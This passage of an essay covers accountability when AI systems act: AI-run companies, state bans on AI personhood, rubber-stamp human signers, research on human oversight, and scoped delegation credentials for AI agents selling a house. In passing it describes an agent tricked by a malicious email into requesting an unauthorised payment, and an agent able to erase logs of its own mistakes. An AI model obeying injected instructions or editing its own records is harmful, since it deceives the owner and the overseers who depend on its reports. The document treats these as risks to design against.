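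Arbel and his colleagues also expect the A-corp to deter the AI systems themselves. An AI agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and an AI manager has less of it when its A-corp loses a lawsuit. The manager therefore has a reason to avoid lawsuits and to keep out agents that do not share its goals. Badly run A-corps would run out of money and close. This deterrence does not require an AI to be conscious or to feel ashamed.

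The proposal largely answers the argument about replaced models, because the A-corp would remain the debtor however often its managers changed, as an ordinary company does when directors leave. The prediction about deterrence is much less certain. It assumes that the managers have stable, long-term goals that a fine would frustrate, and so far it is a theory about how such a market would settle down. Limited liability also remains a problem. An A-corp with £10,000 can lose only £10,000, even if it causes £10 million of damage, so protecting victims would require minimum capital or compulsory insurance. It is also unclear who would explain the A-corp's decisions to an investigator, since the owner might know as little about them as a small shareholder knows about an oil company's.

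### Banning AI persons

Some American states have banned legal personhood for AI. Alexander and Caviola (2026), writing on 1 September, count bills in 12 states since 2022 and bans enacted in four: Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and, most recently, Tennessee. Idaho's law was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state still had no ban in September. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in June.

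Ohio's bill had not become law by September either, but it deals with offices more directly than most. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, an AI system could not be an officer, director or manager of any company, and an attempt to appoint one would be void. An AI system also could not own property or bear liability. Responsibility for harm would fall on the owner or user, or on the developer if a defect caused it, and calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse anyone. This would make an A-corp impossible in Ohio. Alexander and Caviola think the bans already in force may still allow a company run by AI agents.

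The best argument for banning AI legal personhood is that companies would otherwise use AI persons to escape liability. A developer could register its agent as a legal person and give it no money, leaving victims to sue an agent that couldn't pay them. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said he wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the broad bans, accept that AI persons could weaken human accountability, and add that a company could create them in very large numbers.

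No state treats AI systems as legal persons, so the bans mainly stop judges from recognising one on their own initiative. They do not stop a company from putting a risky AI system into a subsidiary with hardly any money, which protects the parent company as well as AI personhood would. Ohio's bill would let victims hold the parent company liable if they proved, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to evade paying damages. But deliberate underfunding is hard to prove, and the bill does not require insurance. A capital requirement like the one for English trust corporations would do more for an injured person than a ban on AI personhood.

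Critics call the bans premature. Alexander and Caviola doubt that today's language models should have legal personhood, but they want to keep it available for more autonomous agents, which might respond to legal incentives. They prefer narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on AI voting. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that none of the laws expires or provides for scientific review. He suggests that Oklahoma should have made its ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it.

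Rost is mainly concerned that several bills also declare AI systems incapable of consciousness. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25–30% for some form of "inner experience" in AI within a decade. His objection to legislating on an unsettled scientific question is fair, but it has little to do with accountability, since companies are legal persons and experience nothing. The fear of locking in a mistake also seems overstated, because a state that wanted A-corps would have to pass a law to create them, and the same law could repeal the ban.

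### What still needs a human being

Any party with money or insurance can pay compensation, human or not, provided it still exists when the claim arrives. A company often meets these conditions better than a person does. The responsible party also need not be human to correct the fault, as long as it controls the software and a regulator can compel it to act. An AI system with enough capital could perhaps do both, if a legislature allowed it.

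Giving a truthful account still seems to require a human. An AI agent can describe what it did, but an investigation also has to establish what the organisation knew, who decided to go ahead, and which warnings they ignored. Investigators get honest answers to such questions partly because people can be imprisoned for lying. The Automated Vehicles Act relies on that threat even though it makes a company responsible for the driving. The need for a human might shrink if future systems proved reliably honest or if investigators could read their reasoning directly, but it would not disappear while humans made the most important decisions.

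Punishment in the full sense also requires someone who can deserve it, and at present only humans can. This does not require a human in every powerful role, because sometimes nobody is at fault. But it does mean that an organisation must not use an AI system to hide a person who is at fault. A rule requiring a human name on each decision would not prevent this, because the person named might have had no say in the decision.

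Experiments could help to show whether a sanction could ever deter an AI system, as Arbel and his colleagues hope. It is harder to see what experiment would settle whether a person ruined by a decision is owed an answer from another human being, even after the insurer has paid in full.

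## Nominal responsibility: when a human signs what a system decided

A rule that requires a human decision-maker often produces only a human signature. The signer may have weighed the case, or may have only nominal responsibility, meaning they are answerable on paper for a decision they neither made nor checked. The problem is older than modern AI. Two well-documented American examples involved ordinary office software, and in both, a rule clearly stated who had to do the checking.

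### The affidavit signers

After the housing crash of 2008, American lenders foreclosed on millions of homes. In many states a lender must go to court to foreclose, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the borrower's account. If the facts are not in dispute, the judge can rule on the documents without a trial, relying heavily on the employee having looked at the account.

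Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. The *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) records his answers to a lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine. Stephan led a team of 14 that received about 400 requests a day from outside law firms, and he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month. He compared the sums owed with the figures in GMAC's computer system, but he did not read the other paragraphs or inspect the exhibits, and he agreed that he did not know whether the rest was true. His staff then took the papers to a notary, but he never appeared before one himself. He estimated that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take over 33 hours, though some were presumably simpler papers, such as mortgage assignments.

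He was not unusual. A OneWest Bank employee testified to spending "not more than 30 seconds" on each document (ProPublica, *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*). Inspectors from the US housing department reviewed the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages and found that two gave employees titles such as vice president only so that they could sign (Anderson, 2012, *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews*). At Bank of America, the ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents in two years (Kirkland, 2012, *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review*). Quality-control staff there checked that the name stamps were straight, and one manager testified that a superior told her to find the sticky note marked "Sign Here" and sign.

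The banks said they had not wrongly evicted anyone. Even if that was true, the affidavits were still false, because the signers swore to knowledge they did not have. The contents were probably not always right either, since the inspectors found that two of the five servicers had claimed unsupported or miscalculated amounts.

In 2012 the five servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The U.S. Department of Justice's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* puts the relief for homeowners at $20 billion and the cash payments at $5 billion, of which about $1.5 billion was for people who had lost their homes. The servicers also had to ensure that anyone who signed an affidavit had personally reviewed the evidence. An independent monitor oversaw their compliance, and they faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or $5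 million for some repeat violations.

### Denials in batches

The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the treatment code with the code for the patient's illness. If the pair is not on Cigna's list, a company doctor, known as a medical director, denies payment.

ProPublica reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." One medical director denied 121,000 claims.

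Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a letter signed by a Cigna medical director denying coverage for a $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to show without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it necessary, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

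Cigna calls the reporting inaccurate. It says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software approves and pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. The company describes the software as simple sorting technology without AI.

Much of this reply is reasonable, since a doctor adds little to the task of matching two codes if the list is medically sound. But then it is hard to see why a doctor should sign the denial. Cigna says its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match, but its former doctors dispute this.

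Several patients sued, noting that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna answered that its doctors were the ones using the tool. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), rejected that reading of the plan, under which an algorithm would count as a medical director "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also found no evidence that PxDx had handled the claims of three of the six patients, so those three could not challenge its use. Cigna has since denied in its formal answer (2025) that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the objection would be the same if clerks matched the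 codes by hand. The case had not reached trial by August 2026, when the parties proposed a timetable running well into 2027 in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### The moral crumple zone

Stephan and the Cigna doctors put their names to work that their employers had arranged. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator in such a position can take the blame when the system fails, even if the operator had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

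One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and without reliable readings the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude and at night, which they had hardly practised because the autopilot normally did it. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The stall warning was then misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to accept and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The plane hit the water a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

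The pilots made serious errors, and a crew that held the plane level would probably have survived. But the people who designed the warning, and those who decided how much manual flying pilots should practise, also contributed to the crash. Many accounts leave them out by attributing it to "pilot error".

The criminal law can have the same effect. After Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company. They charged the test driver, who had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Accident investigators had criticised both her inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it. Such inattention was foreseeable in a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours.

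Office workers also take the blame for systems they do not control. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in health care, finance and management. The bank staff passed on loan decisions made by software, often without knowing the reasons. One said of a rejected customer that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem. They thought the software had not properly accounted for these circumstances, but they could do little to correct it. The interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a bank can give a customer a human to talk to and still leave the customer without an explanation.

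### Do people correct wrong advice?

Governments often respond to worries about automation by requiring a human to supervise it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to supervise algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid answering for faulty systems. He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its human supervisors can do what it expects of them, and submit both to public review.

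Experiments since then mostly support his first criticism. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. They were free to ignore the advice and had been taught that such systems make mistakes. The sample was small, however, and doctors may be more careful with real patients.

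Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants. Without AI, or with an AI that favoured no race, participants chose equally qualified applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor, so telling reviewers to be sceptical may not be enough.

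A third experiment from 2025, by Jacob Beck and colleagues, suggests that the design of a checking job affects how well people catch errors. They had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct the ones they flagged. The extra work made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did.

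Oversight sometimes works well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. A later study of the same office found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Both findings come from a working office, where staff had heard the caller's account, which the score did not use.

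A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. They improved on the AI's results in tasks where people were already better than the AI. Human review is therefore likely to add less accuracy as AI systems improve, and reviewers may start to replace right answers with wrong ones.

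### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection regulators have said in guidance that a company cannot avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve". Under this guidance, the human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

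In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in the article. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA declined to give details, citing trade secrecy, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

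The ruling focuses on where the outcome was settled rather than on the last person in the chain. It also deals with a practical problem, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would otherwise have had no duty to explain it. The American bank staff in the interviews were in much the same position as the lender. But relying "strongly" on a score is a matter of degree. A lender that departs from the score in one case in ten might be exercising judgment, or might only be making exceptions for its best customers.

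Article 22 still allows a company to use a fully automated decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. This brings back the original difficulty, because the human may simply confirm what the system decided.

To make human supervision real, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that supervisors can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Supervisors should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties along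 with the Act's other high-risk rules. When they apply, they will cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither article limits how many cases one person may review in a day.

### Four hundred files

Suppose a benefits office gives one reviewer 400 decisions a day prepared by an AI system, about as many documents as reached Stephan each day. If she works eight hours without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each file.

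Suppose an official has eight hours to review and sign 400 decisions made by a system. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, she can read 48 of them, or 12%. With an error rate of 3%, 12 of the 400 decisions are wrong. If she chooses her 48 files at random and catches every error in them, she will find between one and two of the 12 on average, but she will sign all 400 decisions. Reading every file would take almost 67 hours, so finishing in eight hours would take nine reviewers.

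The office may also make refusing harder than approving. Say approval takes one click and refusal takes a ten-minute memo. If she somehow spotted all twelve errors, the memos would take two hours and leave her 54 seconds for each file. A reviewer who does her job well therefore falls behind one who approves everything.

A signature is evidence that someone decided a case only if the signer had all of the following:

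- Time to reach a view on that case. Neither 1.2 seconds nor 72 is enough for a file that takes ten minutes to read.
- Information beyond the system's own conclusion. The staff in Allegheny County had heard the caller, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly did not open the patient's file.
- Skill, kept up by practice. The Air France pilots were qualified but had rarely flown by hand at that height.
- Authority to refuse, so that the outcome changes when the signer says no. The bank staff mostly lacked it.
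- No penalty for refusing, whether in pay, workload or standing with colleagues. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that departing from the AI's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". At Bank of America, volume counted in performance reviews.

Some professions ask for more than this, as engineering does with its rule on responsible charge.

An auditor can test most of these conditions without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them, and a benefits office could add files with known errors to the reviewer's pile. It could also compare refusal rates. If a reviewer has approved 10,000 files in a row, either the system is extremely good or she is not reviewing its decisions, and the office could use the planted files to find out which.

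If the office decides that nine reviewers cost too much, it could have her read the 48 most doubtful files and sign only those. The senior official who chose that level of checking would answer for letting the other 352 through unread. This is more honest than having her sign all 400, and British law already allows something like it for social security decisions.

### Somebody to sue

A defender of nominal signers can say that they are useful even if they don't read what they sign. A name on a document gives a victim a person to approach first, whereas a company that relies on software alone can send people from one department to another for years.

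Stephan's case is good evidence for this. Bradbury's lawyer could question him because his name was on the affidavit, and his answers helped start the investigations that led to the settlement. If GMAC's computer had issued the affidavits with no name on them, the lawyer might have spent months finding out whom to question. A signer who risks punishment for a false statement also has a reason to refuse to sign, although that threat did not deter the people signing in bulk.

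However, Stephan could mainly explain how the office worked. He could say almost nothing about Bradbury's loan and did not remember signing her affidavit. Her lawyer would have learned more from a log of how GMAC prepared its documents and the name of the manager who designed the process. Sometimes the name on a document was not even that of the person who signed it. At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage papers for lenders, various employees signed the name of a colleague, Linda Green, reportedly because it was short and easy to spell. The former president of DocX, who had run the scheme but was not the person named on the papers, received a five-year prison sentence in 2013.

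Nominal signers also make it easier to end an investigation too soon. If a hospital can dismiss the nurse who approved an AI's wrong dose, it may not ask why she had only 72 seconds to check it. Suing her would do little for the patient, since she could not pay for a serious injury and the patient can usually sue the hospital for her mistakes.

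## Giving authority to AI agents

Anyone who wants to use an AI agent without relying on a nominal signer must first decide which acts the agent may perform and who will answer for each. Suppose a woman in an American state pays a company, the supplier, for an AI agent to sell her house. She tells the agent to ask $500,000, refuse anything below $480,000, and spend at most $3,000 on the sale before 30 June. The selling agent then engages a second AI agent, run by another company, to prepare the documents.

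### Five questions about an act

The rules of churches, courts, notaries and licensing boards suggest five questions to ask about each act in the sale. The list is a synthesis of those rules, and no legislature has adopted it.

1. Does the act change someone's rights, duties or status by being performed? Estimating the price does not, so it is a task. Signing the deed does.
2. Does the rule that governs the act name a natural person, a legal person or only a result? An American notary must be an individual, while a European trust service can be a company. A buyer who wants an accurate floor plan cares only about the result.
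3. Which reason supports the rule: competence, standing, witness, judgment or answerability?
4. Could a company or an insurer meet that reason?
5. What follows if the act proves void, and can anyone undo it?

If state law requires a natural person to perform an act, the owner's AI agent cannot perform it, however weak the reason for the rule, so the owner doesn't need to know that reason. It matters to a legislator who is considering changing the rule, as does whether a company could serve the same purpose. For example, an insurer can compensate a buyer for a defective title, but a company cannot be the fellow citizen a defendant wants on the jury.

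An AI agent's work may be unlawful even if it is called a task. American states generally require a licence to negotiate house sales for others for pay, so the agent's supplier may be breaking the law even if the resulting contract binds the owner and the buyer.

Acts that are harder to undo should get more checking. A homeowner can correct a poor valuation until she accepts an offer. But a forged deed does not transfer ownership, so even an innocent later buyer can lose the house. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, likewise recommends tighter limits on irreversible acts, such as executing a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

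### Whose act it is

In ordinary agency law, an agent binds the principal when acting within the authority the principal has given. Apparent authority can also bind the principal. It exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has power to act. An owner who tells buyers that her estate agent can accept offers may therefore have to honour the agent's acceptance of a $470,000 offer, even if she privately told the agent to refuse it.

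The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The selling software is therefore not an agent in this sense and owes the owner no legal duty of loyalty, though its supplier may.

An AI agent can make a contract for the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every U.S. state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one. If a buyer's agent offers $485,000 for a property overnight and the owner's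 agent accepts, the owner can be bound by the contract before she learns of the offer, provided that she and the buyer had agreed to deal electronically and the other requirements for a land contract are met.

The drafters explain in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. This avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, where two Australian judges found no mental process behind a computer-generated letter.

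Section 14 does not specify what happens when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose it swaps two digits and accepts $458,000. If the program is the owner's instrument, the mistake is hers, and she would probably have to show that the buyer knew or should have known about it, which is harder at $458,000 than at $4,580. When the buyer uses software too, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the winning side's programmer had known and intended, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades.

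Courts have also dealt with chatbots that gave wrong information or made promises. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although another page on the same website ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", treated the chatbot as part of the website, and awarded C$650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

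A German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result in a case about a cosmetic medicine company whose chatbot falsely described its two doctors as specialists. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court held the doctors responsible as managing directors and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. It allowed a further appeal.

In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise to pay a user ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The chatbot had invented a university campus. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that an AI cannot act as an agent or representative and that the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider. Sixth Tone reports that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to express intent on its behalf.

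These rulings can be reconciled. None of the courts treated the chatbot as a separate party responsible for its own statements. Air Canada had to pay because it was careless about the fare information it gave, and Moffatt relied on that information when buying tickets. The Chinese user wanted the court to enforce a promise that nobody had authorised. The house owner differs from the Chinese developer because she has told her agent to make and accept offers.

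She may also have to answer for its statements to buyers. If it falsely describes the roof as new, she cannot safely blame the software. A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, as DLA Piper notes.

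### Permissions that a machine can check

If a homeowner gives an agent her passwords and tells it to sell her house, the bank's computer cannot distinguish her from the agent, or a payment she wanted from one she had forbidden. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends making delegation explicit, through a token or credential that other systems can examine, and scoping it to particular operations, resources, purposes and times.

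A delegation credential is a digital document in which a principal grants an agent specified powers. The principal signs it with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) list what such a credential should record, including its purpose, whom the agent may deal with, limits on each payment and on total spending, how long the authority lasts, whether the agent may delegate further, and the conditions for revoking it. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the list is sensible for any supplier's software.

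Proving an agent's identity does not prove its authority. Blackburn and colleagues point out that an agent can produce a valid signature after its authority has ended, or on a payment that differs from the one a human approved. Identity is also less stable for software than for people. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn that someone could register an agent, build its reputation, and then secretly replace the model behind it. They propose tying the agent's identity to a fingerprint of the model and to the agent's observed behaviour, as well as to a key and a responsible human.

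It is often safer not to give the agent credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one arrangement in which a separate custodian holds them, checks each request against the grant, and carries out only those that match. The selling agent could then ask the custodian to pay a $400 photography bill without holding the owner's card number. If a malicious message in a buyer's email tricked the agent into requesting $4,000, the custodian would refuse.

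Every request should also be logged. For dealings between agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation it used, the time and the outcome. A party other than the agent should keep this log, since an agent that could edit it could erase the record of its mistakes.

Expiry dates limit the damage from a forgotten permission, and revocation ends a permission before it expires. Revocation is more complicated when several people have authorised the same agent. Suppose the woman owns the house jointly with her brother, and each has separately allowed the document agent to read the title papers. Under a method called VERA, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also covers, a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If she withdraws her permission,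 the agent can still read the papers under her brother's. That is reasonable for documents he is entitled to share, but it would be wrong for a sale that needs both owners' approval. A sale requires what *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls group delegation, which is valid only if a set number of principals approve.

Technical limits on an agent do not automatically bind outsiders. If the owner tells buyers that her agent can accept offers but hides her $480,000 minimum, a court might apply the reasoning behind apparent authority and hold her to a sale below that price. If she publishes the credential containing the minimum, buyers will offer only $480,000. She could let the agent negotiate but tell buyers that only she can accept an offer, or use a service that confirms whether a specific offer is within the agent's authority without revealing the limit. The service would have to cap the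 number of queries, or a buyer's agent could find the minimum by trying one price after another.

Websites may also object to the agent using them. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether account holders can use an agent. If platforms decide, they can block useful agents to protect their own business, but if users decide, agents may overload systems or expose other people's data. Zhang and Xu favour protecting access for agents that meet certified standards for authorisation, auditing and security. Without this protection, a property website might lawfully exclude the selling agent even though the owner has authorised all its actions. The paper's simulations illustrate the argument but do not estimate how much the protection would help in practice.

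### The second agent gets less

When the selling agent engages the document agent, the containment rule limits each delegate's authority to a subset of its delegator's. In the formal version in *DelegateGuard* (2026), the new grant must stay within the purpose of the old one and can permit only the kinds of data, operations and destinations that the old one permits. Its depth, the number of further levels of delegation it allows, must be smaller. A grant with a depth of zero permits no delegation, so every chain has to end.

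*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that the new grant cannot expire later than the old one or exceed the old one's remaining budget. By the time the selling agent needs help, it has spent $1,800 of its $3,000 on photographs, advertising and an inspection.

| Limit | Selling agent | Document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sell the house | Prepare the sale documents |
| Data | Minimum price, title papers, mortgage balance | Title papers and mortgage balance |
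| Spending | $3,000 in total, $1,200 of it left | $700 |
| Expiry | 30 June | 15 May |
| Further delegation | One level | None |

The document agent does not see the minimum price because it does not need that figure and might leak it to a buyer. The grant would fail if it included a $1,300 budget or ran until 1 July.

When an agent passes on part of its spending authority, the system must deduct that amount from what the agent has left, because grants that are each within the limit can exceed it together. Suppose the selling agent, with $1,200 remaining, also gives $700 to a third agent that arranges viewings. Each grant is below $1,200, but together they allow $1,400. Deducting the first $700 when it is granted leaves only $500 for the next grant. Blackburn and colleagues describe the same danger when two payments are checked against the same balance at the same moment, and prevent it by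 reserving the money before either payment can proceed.

The containment rule follows the principle that nobody can give what they do not have. It is a good rule for spending permissions. It also means that no chain of delegation can produce a power that the first person in the chain lacked. For example, an owner cannot notarise her own deed, so an agent whose authority comes from her cannot notarise it either.

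### Responsibility does not shrink with authority

If the selling agent passes on a quarter of its budget, its supplier keeps all of its responsibility. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, an agent is responsible for everything it has taken on, even when a subcontractor is at fault. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A claims compensation from B for C's mistake, and B then claims from C. For current AI agents, these claims have to be between the people and companies behind them, because the software usually has nothing to pay with.

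*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to managing the work. An agent that asks another agent to do a task must monitor the delegation and intervene if something threatens the result. This duty lasts until the other agent declines or the commitment ends. The second agent has no duty to do the task while the request is pending. For example, a selling agent that has only requested a title search cannot report that someone else is dealing with it.

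*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) takes the opposite approach and divides responsibility into shares. Suppose the owner delegates 90% of the decision to the selling agent, which passes 80% of that to the document agent. The selling agent's share is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18, and the document agent's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. These shares add up to 0.90, although *SBD* includes a proof that the shares always add up to one. The formula leaves out the first delegator, here the owner, so the total equals the fraction she delegated. Giving her the missing 0.10 would bring the total to one.

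The more serious problem is that an agent can reduce its share to zero by delegating everything. Suppose the document agent overlooks a $10,000 debt secured on the house, and the owner has to pay it. If responsibility is divided into shares, she can recover only $1,800 from her own supplier and must pursue a company she never chose for $7,200. If it isn't divided, she can claim the full $10,000 from her supplier, subject to their contract. The two companies could still use the shares to settle accounts between themselves afterwards.

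Singapore's government takes a similar view of organisations that use AI agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises them to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Organisations should allocate duties among developers, deployers and users, and require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. This advice fits the house sale well, but it is voluntary, so the owner would still need a contract or a statute to recover her $10,000.

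### The house sale, step by step

The table is for a state that allows remote notarisation and electronic registration. Details vary by state, and some require a lawyer for parts of the sale.

| Step | Who may act | Who answers | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | The selling agent, within the owner's limits | The owner for the limits, the supplier for a careless valuation | Her signed instructions and the comparable sales used |
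| Drafting | The document agent, or a lawyer where the law requires one | The supplier to the owner, then the document company or lawyer | Every version of the contract, with the source of each change |
| Identity check | A verification company's software and the notary, with the owner present on video | The company and the notary | The test results and the recording |
| Signature | The owner, or a person or company with her power of attorney | Whoever signs, and the owner as principal | The signed contract and deed |
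| Notarisation | A commissioned notary | The notary | The certificate, the recording and any journal entry |
| Payment | A settlement company, on instructions the owner has approved | The settlement company | The approved instructions and the bank's confirmation |
| Registration | The county recorder, after software submits the deed | The settlement company for filing, the county for its register | The recording number and time |

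Pricing and drafting are mostly tasks, but the seller's disclosure form is different. Many states require sellers to disclose defects they know about. The document agent can fill in the form from inspection reports, but only the owner knows that the cellar floods every spring. She should read and sign the disclosure herself, because it is a statement about her own knowledge.

The signature covers two separate acts. The contract obliges her to sell, and section 14 of UETA suggests that the selling agent could conclude it. Some doubt remains because contracts for land must normally be in writing and signed, and UETA defines an electronic signature as one that a person executes or adopts with intent to sign. Signing the contract herself takes a minute, removes the doubt, and gives her a chance to notice a price of $458,000.

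A homeowner who is abroad can give a friend or a company power of attorney to sign the deed that transfers her house. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many states have adopted, the holder must be a "person", which includes a company but not a piece of software. A notary, by contrast, must be a natural person. A company holding the power of attorney would still have to send an employee to acknowledge the deed before the notary.

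A deed notarized under an expired commission still binds the owner and the buyer in most states, though it may not be properly registered until someone corrects it. But if an impostor signed the deed, nobody can correct it, and the real owner keeps the house. The identity check therefore deserves more money than the drafting, even though drafting takes more work.

The agent's authority over the sale payment needs a separate limit. At a price of $485,000, with $210,000 left on the mortgage and $25,000 in taxes and fees, the owner should receive $250,000. The selling agent's $3,000 budget gives it no authority over this money. Fraudsters often try to change the account number just before such a payment, and a bank may not be able to recover the money. Blackburn and colleagues propose that the owner approve a digest, a short code calculated from the exact payee, account, amount and other details.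 If a single digit of the account number changes, the code no longer matches and the payment stops. This helps only if the screen showed her the right account when she approved the payment, so she should confirm the number through a channel the agent does not control.

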